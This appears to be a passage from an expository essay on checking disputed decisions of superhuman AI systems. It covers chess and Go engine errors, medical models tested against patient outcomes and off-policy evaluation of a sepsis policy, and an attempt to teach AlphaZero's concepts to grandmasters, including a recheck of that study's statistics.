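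Researchers can also retrain the network on the disputed position and its variations. The KataGo site describes a network trained on a famously difficult Go problem from the 1700s. In 2019 it found several important new moves, which researchers then developed through years of human and computer analysis. Retraining can correct an error that more search would only repeat, but people still need to check the new moves because retraining can also introduce errors.

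### Whether two engines are independent

Two engines from different developers can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same games, if one learned from the other's evaluations, or if they use similar networks, training methods or searches. Stockfish, for example, searches very differently from Leela, but its developers train its evaluation network on data from the Leela project. Its agreement with Leela is therefore better evidence about a short tactic than about a long-term judgement that both networks may have learned from the same data.

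To compare engines, we should give them the same positions, because game results can make them look more independent than they are. The attacker that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman Go program. But Wu reports in *Go has been un-solved* that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged rings when he gave them the same test positions. The attacker had learned to predict KataGo's moves, so the other programs may have avoided the trap just by playing different moves.

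The best test for shared errors uses positions with known answers. Suppose one engine is wrong on 50 of 1,000 solved positions and another is wrong on 60. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 3 positions. If both are wrong on 30, the second engine catches only 20 of the first engine's 50 errors, or 40%. In the calculation above, agreement from an engine like this would reduce the chance that the policy was wrong from 7.5% to about 5%, rather than to 0.8%.

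Engines will fail on some of the same positions just because those positions are hard, so the comparison should use positions of similar difficulty. Choosing the same wrong move is stronger evidence of a shared error than choosing different ones. The solved positions should also resemble the disputed one, but such positions are hard to find for a slow middlegame plan like the one behind Qc1. Without them, AlphaZero and Leela should count as little more than one engine on Qc1, because Leela uses AlphaZero's methods. Agreement from Stockfish would add more evidence, especially if it found no tactical answer for Black.

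## Testing explanations against recorded outcomes

When an explanation of a medical policy implies something about patient outcomes that experts deny, hospital records of what happened to millions of patients can help decide who is right. A chess engine can play both disputed moves from the same position and compare the results, but a doctor can't undo a treatment and try another, and no solver can work out how an illness will develop.

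Most of the medical models researchers have tested this way aren't superhuman policies. Several only make predictions, and nobody has shown that the others beat good doctors overall. But the disputes about them resemble the one over Qc1, and the same tests would work for any model whose decisions have recorded outcomes.

### Designing the test

Suppose a hospital's model rates patients with a slightly abnormal blood result as high-risk, and the explanation is that the result is an early sign of infection. The doctors say it is harmless. A fair test would go like this:

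1. Turn the explanation into a prediction on which the model and the doctors differ. For example, patients with the abnormal result and no other sign of infection will develop an infection within 30 days more often than similar patients with a normal result. A prediction about patients with a high fever would be useless, because the doctors would agree with it.
2. Fix the prediction before anyone sees the results. This includes which patients count, what counts as an infection, and which result would count against each side. If someone tries 20 unrelated definitions and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%.
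3. Collect cases from another time or place. Patients from the same hospital and year may share quirks of record-keeping that the model has learned.
4. Score only the disagreements. If the model and the doctors agree about 95% of patients, the model's overall accuracy says little about the other 5%.

The number of cases needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. To compare success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two groups, each group needs about

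$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 390 cases per group, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560.

Fewer cases are enough if the model and the doctor both make yes-or-no predictions about the same patients, because exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. About 194 disagreements can then distinguish a model that is right in 60% of them from one that is right in 50%. But if the two disagree about only 5% of patients, finding 194 disagreements takes about 3,900 patients.

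Recorded outcomes can test a rule, but rarely a single decision. A patient with a 10% risk of dying will probably survive, so survival doesn't show that the doctor was right to send the patient home.

### A true pattern and fatal advice

A prediction can match recorded outcomes even when acting on it would be dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but those the researchers consulted said the rule probably reflected a real pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

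*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how both could be true. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in a model that people can read directly. The model adds up a score for each of 46 features and ten pairs of features, then converts the total into a probability of death. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.857, meaning it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 85.7% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and standard logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.843.

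The asthma score is one of the numbers the model adds up, so "the model rated this patient as safer because of asthma" is a faithful explanation. The prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often would probably pass a held-out test too. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and 6% of those with asthma die under the intensive care they usually get, but 25% of them would die at home. A test on new patients would show death rates of 6% with asthma and 11% without, as the model predicts. The prediction would also pass in another city, as long as doctors there also treat asthma as dangerous. If a hospital relied on the model and sent 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma home, 250 would die instead of 60.

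The test estimates P(death | asthma) under usual care, but the hospital needs to know P(death | asthma, sent home). If hardly any patients with asthma went home, more records of the same kind won't help estimate the second probability. Whether the model is right therefore depends on what people use it for. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

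The doctors' objection deserved a lot of weight because they could name a cause that others could look for. A researcher could compare patients with and without asthma who received the same level of care. If asthma then raised the risk or made no difference to it, that would support the doctors. The comparison would be imperfect, because doctors choose the level of care partly by how ill a patient looks. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical.

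Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma score or letting experts change it. That relies on the experts being right, as they almost certainly are about asthma. The case is less clear for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, to whom the model also gives lower risks. The researchers suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before changing the scores.

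Sometimes an explanation looks wrong because of how staff filled in the records. The model predicts high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but doesn't seem to distinguish between rates from 40 to 120 beats per minute. When the researchers checked, they found no recorded rates in that range. For 91% of patients the database gave the heart rate as 0, apparently because staff hadn't measured it or assumed it was normal. Experts can settle a dispute about that part of the graph by checking the records, without a clinical trial.

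### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

In another dispute, recorded outcomes cast doubt on the experts' usual measure. Doctors grade knee arthritis by the damage visible on an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Researchers had therefore suggested causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the standard grading system is based on decades-old studies of White British patients, so it may miss some physical causes.

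Researchers trained a network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported. The patients' reports let them check radiologists' grades of the X-rays without relying on radiologists' opinions. They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the rest. The gap was 9.7 points when they compared patients with the same X-ray grade, and 6.1 when they compared patients with the same network score.

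Slides from the National Academies give these reductions as 9% and 43%, and conclude that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. The network's scores also predicted later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had about 50% higher odds of severe pain at later visits.

The argument is weakest in the step from "the image predicts pain" to "the knee causes it". Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily that kind of step can fail. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the same national collection to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Dartmouth Health, where the work took place, reports that the networks were surprisingly accurate, although knees contain no such information. The images presumably contain traces of something associated with diet, such as where staff took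 the X-ray. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers used ResNet18, a simple standard network. The pain network has the same design.

The pain researchers had anticipated some of these problems. Their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race or similar income, and they found no sign that it relied on one recruitment site or on marks in the images. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it explained much less of the racial gap than networks trained on the same number of patients from a mixed group. That is what we would expect if the network had learned physical signs that are more common in Black patients, though it could also have learned shortcuts from the mixed group.

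There is therefore fairly good evidence that standard grades miss something in the X-rays, but weaker evidence that the missing information is a treatable problem in the knee. The researchers couldn't identify the features the network uses, so nobody could teach radiologists to look for them, whereas others have taught pathologists to look for a feature that a machine found. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, so even if it is right about the average gap, it may be wrong about many individual patients.

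Using the network's score instead of the standard grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The pain reports can't show whether those operations would help.

### Checking an apparent superhuman skill

A more detailed measurement can sometimes expose a shortcut directly. Pathologists can find cancer in a tissue slide, but they can't see which genetic mutation caused it, so they send samples away for molecular tests. Articles in leading journals have reported that neural networks could identify mutations from ordinary slides. If an expert objected that the mutation wasn't visible, a supporter could answer that this was why the skill was superhuman.

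Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University tested the claim for KRAS, a gene whose mutations cause about 20% of lung cancers. The group used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours and used molecular tests to find which clusters had the mutation. They could then check the network's answer for each cluster against the test result, even though no person could see the difference between clusters with and without the mutation.

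The network's predictions were guesses, and often wrong. It had done better on ordinary slides by using visible features that are associated with the mutation but aren't signs of it. In one example, it correctly classified a whole slide as having no KRAS mutation but wrongly identified the mutation in some of the cells. A test that scored only whole slides would have counted this as correct.

Testing only on slides from another hospital might not have exposed the problem, because the same features may be associated with the mutation there too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes the same risk with chest X-rays. Researchers had often trained COVID detectors on positive and negative images from separate collections, so the models could learn differences between the collections instead of signs of the disease. Some of these shortcuts also worked on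 outside data. The laser experiment was more informative because it changed what the researchers measured as well as where the samples came from.

Serre's group doesn't think that every superhuman visual skill is an illusion. In 2021 it found that a network could detect dying cells with superhuman speed and accuracy. More recent work on KRAS is also mixed:

- *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations*, from 2026, tested networks on pancreatic cancer slides from a hospital whose slides hadn't been part of training. The best had an AUC above 0.70. The study concludes that the slides contain a measurable but limited signal, enough to help choose samples for molecular testing.
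- A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, describes weaker results for bowel cancer. One study had an AUC of about 0.60, and another found that performance fell when networks moved to a hospital in Seoul.
- ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) reports on a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Researchers at the University of Warwick compared several leading methods and found that many may rely on statistical shortcuts.

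These results are compatible. Some cancers with KRAS mutations grow in unusual patterns, so a network can predict the mutation better than chance without detecting it in particular cells. That may be good enough for deciding which samples to test first. But good predictions for whole slides don't establish the stronger claim that the network detects the mutation in these cells.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

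Records often lack the result needed to judge a disagreement, because doctors' decisions determine which results exist. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) had this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, which studies whether emergency doctors test the right patients for heart attack, meaning a new blockage in the arteries supplying the heart. Their data covered 246,265 visits to a leading hospital. They used a model with 16,405 variables to predict how likely a test was to find a blockage that needed treatment, and examined its predictions on patients excluded from its training.

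Disagreements about tested patients were fairly easy to judge. Only about 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. By a common standard of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of all the tests weren't worth their cost. For most of these low-risk patients, the model correctly predicted little need for a test.

Untested patients were harder to assess because nobody knows what their tests would have found. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and doctors test 40 of them and find 20 blockages. The true rate among the 100 is 20% if none of the other 60 has a blockage and 80% if all of them do. It is 50% if the untested patients have blockages at the same rate as the tested ones, but they may not, because the doctors may have had good reasons for choosing the 40 they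 tested.

Doctors in this hospital did have good reasons for not testing patients the model rated as high-risk. If the model's predictions were right, testing these patients would have found 2,738 blockages. Doctors had found only 266 in all the tested patients in the same held-out data. Part of the explanation was that doctors had often seen an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the model didn't use. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group.

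Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for an outcome they could observe whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. They counted patients who died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or turned out to have heart damage within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event reaches 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so the doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. These groups made up only 0.15% and 0.75% of untested patients, so it is important to score disagreements separately, where the overall rate can't hide them. The true rates may have been higher, because the records usually missed events other than death if patients went to a different hospital system.

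The doctors could still reply that they had recognised the danger but considered these patients too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked at patients who hadn't even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to almost anyone they suspect has heart trouble. Among the highest-risk quarter, 27.4% had no ECG, and 4.3% of those patients had an adverse event. The doctors apparently hadn't suspected a problem in these cases.

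Even this doesn't prove that testing would have helped. To find out whether it would, the researchers used a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a planned trial affects who gets a treatment. Some shifts at the hospital test more patients than others, and when patients fall ill doesn't depend on who is on duty. On a Monday evening, for example, a patient in the highest-risk group had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least.

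On average, patients did no better on shifts that tested more, but high-risk patients did. The researchers estimated that testing the riskiest fifth of patients at the rate of the highest-testing quarter of shifts would lower their one-year mortality by 2.5 percentage points, from 7.7%. This assumes that the shifts received similar patients and that staff who ordered more tests didn't also give better care in other ways. These assumptions seem reasonable, because the measured differences between patients were small and the benefit appeared only among those at high risk of a blockage. But the method can't measure the effect of testing on patients whom no shift would test.

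The model overestimated the danger for many untested patients because it lacked information that doctors had. But the doctors also missed a group of patients who were in real danger, and tested many others who weren't. They seem to have relied too much on obvious symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of the same kind for predicting blockages used 224.

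Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients across the United States who had Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They again found unnecessary tests and high-risk patients who weren't tested. These records didn't include ECGs or shift times, so they couldn't repeat the checks that had answered the doctors' most plausible objections.

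### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Doctors make a single decision about whether to order a test, but they treat some illnesses, such as sepsis, with a sequence of decisions over several days. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they disagree about the best doses.

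In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed a policy for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor. They split each patient's treatment, up to a maximum of 72 hours, into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to describe the patient. At each step, the policy chose one of 25 dose combinations. They trained it on intensive-care records from one hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Doctors in the test hospitals gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

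No doctor had followed the policy, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if they had. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. If $s_t$ is the patient's condition at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the treatment the doctor gave, the weight for a patient with $T$ steps is

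$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would. Suppose the new policy would choose each of two recorded treatments 90% of the time, and doctors choose the first 30% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The weight is then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. In the version that Komorowski and colleagues used, the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' results $R_i$:

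$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The scale ran from −100 to +100, with survival scored positively and death negatively. The median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. If every survivor counted +100 and every death −100, deaths would fall from about 22% to about 8%. This conversion is rough, since 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Even so, it would be an extraordinary improvement from adjusting two existing treatments, when attempts to develop new ones over the previous decade or more had failed.

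The estimate depends on having enough patients whom doctors treated roughly as the policy would. If the policy always makes the same choice in the same condition, its probability for any other treatment is 0, so a patient's weight is 0 if the doctor departs from the policy even once. If doctors take a contested action 2% of the time and each decision is independent, they take it five times in a row for $0.02^5$ of patients, or about 1 in 300 million. The chance of finding at least one such patient among 79,073 is about 1 in 4,000.

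The table shows how many of the 79,073 patients we would expect to match a policy at every step. Eighteen steps cover 72 hours.

| Doctors choose the policy's action | Matching patients over 5 steps | Matching patients over 18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 46,692 | 11,868 |
| 50% of the time | 2,471 | 0.3 |
| 20% of the time | 25 | practically none |
| 2% of the time | 0.00025 | practically none |

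In the test hospitals, doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time and close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, so more patients will match than the table implies. But many of the matches will be patients who needed little treatment, for whom the policy and the doctors both chose no vasopressor at every step, so they provide no evidence about the disputed doses.

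Researchers can measure this problem with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. Suppose instead that one patient out of 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the other 999 each have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size is then about 4, and the estimate depends mostly on whether one person survived. An evaluation that reports 79,073 admissions without an effective sample size may therefore seem much more reliable than it is.

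Making the new policy slightly random keeps more patients in the calculation, but the policy being evaluated is then slightly different. Other methods estimate the missing outcomes with a model of how patients respond to treatment. Their results depend on that model, which may share the policy's mistakes, just as a chess search can share the errors of the network that guides it.

When experts dispute a decision, it is often better to test one departure from normal care at a time. Suppose doctors give a particular vasopressor dose 2% of the time in a certain condition. If all 79,073 patients were in that condition at some point, about 1,600 of them would have received the dose. We could compare their survival with that of similar patients who didn't receive it, leaving all later treatment to the doctors. This would test the disputed decision, though not the whole policy.

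Even a large effective sample can't correct for information missing from the records. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse, and nobody records how they look, the drug will seem more dangerous than it is. Komorowski and colleagues also compared deaths directly, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations. Even a bad policy can produce this pattern. Suppose doctors give no vasopressor to 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and treat 200 severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. A policy of never giving vasopressors would match the treatment of the mildly ill patients, so patients whose treatment matched the policy would die much less often than the others. But if doctors adopted it, more of the severely ill patients might die.

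The researchers also picked the version of their model, out of 500, with the best cautious estimate on a validation set. This tends to favour a version whose estimate is too high by luck. Testing the chosen version at other hospitals helps to correct for this, but not for weaknesses in the evaluation method, because they used similar methods there.

Other researchers soon questioned the work. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* examines the treatments that the policy suggests for individual patients. This is useful alongside an average, because a high average can hide strange recommendations, such as a dose that jumps from zero to the maximum within four hours. A strange recommendation would show where to check how many real patients received that dose, though it wouldn't prove that the dose is wrong. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues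 (2019) discussed their published work in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, after several reviews had appeared.

The original study also checked the policy's reasons by estimating which variables were most important for its recommendations. The researchers found that these were mostly sensible and called the decisions clinically interpretable. This shows that the policy uses roughly the same information as doctors do, but not that giving more vasopressor is the right response to that information.

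### What needs a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the disputed treatment, so the groups are alike on average in everything else that affects the result, including how ill the patients looked and other factors nobody recorded. A trial can also test treatments that doctors almost never choose, which no amount of past data can do. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their policy needed testing in clinical trials.

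A trial works best if it randomises only the patients about whom the model and the doctors disagree. In the heart-attack case, for example, researchers could ask doctors whether they plan to test each patient, then randomly assign half of the high-risk patients the doctors wouldn't test to be tested anyway. If testing lowered one-year mortality from 7.7% to 5.2%, as the natural experiment suggests it might, the trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group.

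Including everyone who comes to the emergency department would be wasteful. If disputed patients make up 1% of visitors, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points among them becomes 0.025 points overall. With an overall mortality of 2%, the trial would need almost 5 million people in each group to detect that difference.

A trial can show that a treatment works without testing the reason given for it. One suggested explanation for giving vasopressors early in sepsis is that it lets doctors avoid giving too much fluid. To test this, researchers could run two trials that randomise patients to early or later vasopressors. Doctors would be free to adjust fluids in the first trial, and both groups would follow the same fluid plan in the second. If early vasopressors help only when doctors can reduce fluids, the explanation is probably right. If they help just as much under the fixed plan, the treatment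 works but the explanation is wrong.

Some disputes can't be tested in a randomized trial. No ethical hospital would randomly send pneumonia patients with asthma home to see whether they die. Researchers can still look for natural experiments, such as hospitals that admit different shares of these patients to intensive care when beds are short. But if every doctor treats such patients intensively, researchers can't learn from the records what would happen with less treatment, and the decision has to rest on what doctors know about how asthma and pneumonia affect the lungs.

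## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

Chess players can also test a disputed idea by learning it and seeing whether they then choose better moves. Schut and colleagues tried this with ideas they had extracted from AlphaZero. They gave four grandmasters a set of puzzles, showed them AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then gave them new puzzles on the same ideas. This is a more demanding test than asking for approval, because a grandmaster who says that Qc1 makes sense may only be deferring to a stronger player, whereas starting to find similar moves without help requires having learned something.

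All four players held or had held a world championship title. According to Schut, three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

### Choosing which ideas to teach

The researchers looked for ideas in 3,974 positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Both versions are superhuman, so an idea found in only one of them is probably one that AlphaZero learned late and people may not know. The positions came from self-play games, which Schut started from a wide range of standard openings to get variety.

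To decide which layers of the network to search, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The board positions themselves had almost the same rank in both sets (728 and 730), so the difference isn't simply due to greater variety in AlphaZero's positions. The network apparently represents something in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, though the extra directions may not correspond to good ideas.

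This process produced far more concept vectors than anyone could teach. The researchers therefore tried each vector on a machine pupil first:

1. They searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes of the concept, and divided these at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the pupil they took a version of AlphaZero saved partway through its training. It had to know how to play chess but agree with the finished program's first choice on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.
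3. They trained the pupil to imitate the finished program's move probabilities, going through the training set 50 times.
4. They measured how often the pupil and the finished program then chose the same move in the test set.

For comparison, the researchers trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The pupils trained on a concept's prototypes did better on unseen prototypes of that concept, reaching a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than the pupils trained on random positions, so training on prototypes improved their play in general as well as on the particular concept.

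This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% requirement, so many of the vectors may have been removed because they had no suitable pupil, not because a pupil failed to learn them.

Next came a test of novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector $v$ out of $k$ directions taken from the activations for human games, and then out of $k$ directions from AlphaZero's games. If $\hat v_k^{\text{human}}$ and $\hat v_k^{\text{AZ}}$ are the closest they could get, the novelty score is

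$$\lVert v-\hat v_k^{\text{human}}\rVert^2-\lVert v-\hat v_k^{\text{AZ}}\rVert^2$$

For example, if the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the score is 0.08. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, 24 passed the first filter and about 17 passed both.

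The novelty filter is not very strict. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so we expect AlphaZero's directions to fit them somewhat better even when the idea is familiar. Schut and colleagues also accept that their new concepts may be close relatives of known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term pressure. The new part may be the kind of position in which AlphaZero applies them.

Finally, Schut and colleagues filtered the prototypes of the surviving concepts for quality and complexity. Their preprint describes using self-play from each position to confirm AlphaZero's value estimate. This check catches an estimate that falls sharply over the following moves, but not a mistake that both sides make, like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

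### What the grandmasters did

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept:

- In phase 1, they had two hours to solve 12 or 16 puzzles. This measured how well they did before any teaching.
- In phase 2, they had an hour to study the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's calculations.
- In phase 3, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

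With 12 puzzles, this gave the players ten minutes to solve each one and five minutes to study it. The split between phase 1 and phase 3 puzzles was random. At each stage the players also wrote a summary of their thinking, and a right move with wrong reasoning counted as incorrect.

The calculations consisted of AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives, such as 9.Be3 in the 9.Bg5 puzzle. The players couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero, though Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future so that players can find out why their own solution was worse. The players also never saw a name or description for any concept, so the study tests whether people can learn from AlphaZero's examples, but it doesn't test descriptions such as "regroup on the queenside".

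The researchers gave each player different concepts because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn. This let them try 13 concepts, about a tenth of those they had found. But it also means the result for each concept depends on one person and about eight puzzles.

### The scores

The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and Schut and colleagues later published the counts:

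| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives 44% for the fourth player's second score, which fits 7 out of 16 puzzles. The journal version changed the count to 7 out of 15 but still gives the improvement as 6%. With 15 puzzles, the improvement is 9 percentage points.

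All four players improved. Without any real change, if each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would do better one time in 16. The first player accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved, and had the most room to improve. A player who does unusually badly at first also tends to do better the second time without any teaching.

The players had solved a quarter of the puzzles before they saw any of AlphaZero's analysis, so the puzzles weren't beyond their ability, even though the researchers had selected the concepts for novelty. The players may not have known the concepts behind the puzzles they solved, because a strong player can find a good move for other reasons.

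### Rechecking the statistics

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which matches the table's 11 extra puzzles across 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error measures how far the average might be off by chance, and an average seven standard errors above zero would be very strong evidence of a real gain.

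But 0.12 can't be the usual standard error of these gains. For gains $d_i$ on $n$ concepts, with average $\bar d$, the usual formula is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n-1}}$$

With 13 concepts, a standard error of 0.12 requires a standard deviation of 0.43 puzzles. The gains are whole numbers, so players must have solved at least one fewer puzzle on each of the two concepts where they got worse. Those two losses alone make the standard deviation at least 0.75.

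The least spread-out gains that fit the published results are five gains of 2, three of 1, three of 0 and two losses of 1, which add up to the required 11. Their standard deviation is 1.14, which gives a standard error of 0.32, the smallest the published results allow.

Neither the journal article nor Schut's thesis gives a formula for the 0.12. A missing square root might explain the figure, since dividing the variance by 13 gives 0.10 for the pattern above and slightly more for less even patterns. The individual answers would show whether this is right, but the researchers withheld them to protect the players' privacy.

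With the smallest possible standard error, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. A t-test then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.54 puzzles and a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur about 2% of the time if there were no real effect. Some less even patterns that also fit every player's total give a p-value above 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance.

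A sign test avoids the problem because it uses only the direction of each change. Three concepts were unchanged, and the other ten split 8 to 2. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 112 times in 1,024, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. This test is weak because it ignores how large the gains were. Both tests also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than either test indicates.

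So the improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the published standard error implies. Schut and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that drawing statistical conclusions would take a larger study. In their preprint's abstract, they call the work an important first milestone in advancing human knowledge, but in the later abstract they describe a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, which fits the numbers better.

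### An idea that one player may have learned

The 9.Bg5 puzzle belongs to the concept that the researchers present as their main success. A grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Schut describes the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by exploiting tactical weaknesses.

In another phase 1 puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move Qd2. The grandmaster wanted to advance a kingside pawn with 21.g5. AlphaZero's plan also involves the queenside, where it prepares to push a pawn to b4 even though White's king is on b1. Players normally leave the pawns near their king unmoved to protect it. In one line, White gives up the b-pawn, and the rooks then cross from the kingside to attack Black's king. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster said that playing for b4 "is not natural".

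In phase 3, the same grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in two new positions. In one, White plays 24.Bb3, which attacks a pawn and ties a Black rook to its defence before White starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black plays 22...Bc6 to discourage White from advancing a pawn to f4. If White advances anyway, Black can exchange pawns there and weaken White's pawn structure.

These moves resemble the earlier ones, since each limits what the opponent can do before the player acts elsewhere, but the grandmaster may already have been able to find them. Suppose this grandmaster could solve exactly two of the eight puzzles without teaching. The random split would put both in phase 3 with probability 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%, and the score would then go from 0 to 2 even if the grandmaster had learned nothing.

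It is also unclear what the concept is. Schut concedes that the examples have no obvious common element, and tried to describe the concept by linking it to ones that people had already named, using a statistical model of which concepts appear in the same positions. The strongest links were with "space" (control of territory) and "recapture".

Pupil networks trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links contain some information. But the full graph includes 180,609 of the 625,681 possible links (29%), so a link to a familiar concept does little to distinguish one concept from another. A player who knows only that the idea is related to space still doesn't know when to play Qd2.

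Schut suspects that the difference between AlphaZero and people lies in when they apply a concept. People learn rules of thumb, such as developing the pieces and getting the king to safety early, that influence which plans they consider. AlphaZero learned without such rules. It switches between the two sides of the board more readily and gives less weight to material. If this is right, a grandmaster could know every idea in AlphaZero's plan and still never consider the move. Qc1 fits this suggestion, because grandmasters know how to regroup pieces but wouldn't expect to do it in the middle of an attack.

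### An idea that a player didn't learn

Another concept involves gaining space and improving one's position while behind in material. In a phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down, and both AlphaZero and the grandmaster chose to advance a pawn to g4. The grandmaster understood the general plan but said that putting the queen on g2, as AlphaZero sometimes does next, "didn't occur to me".

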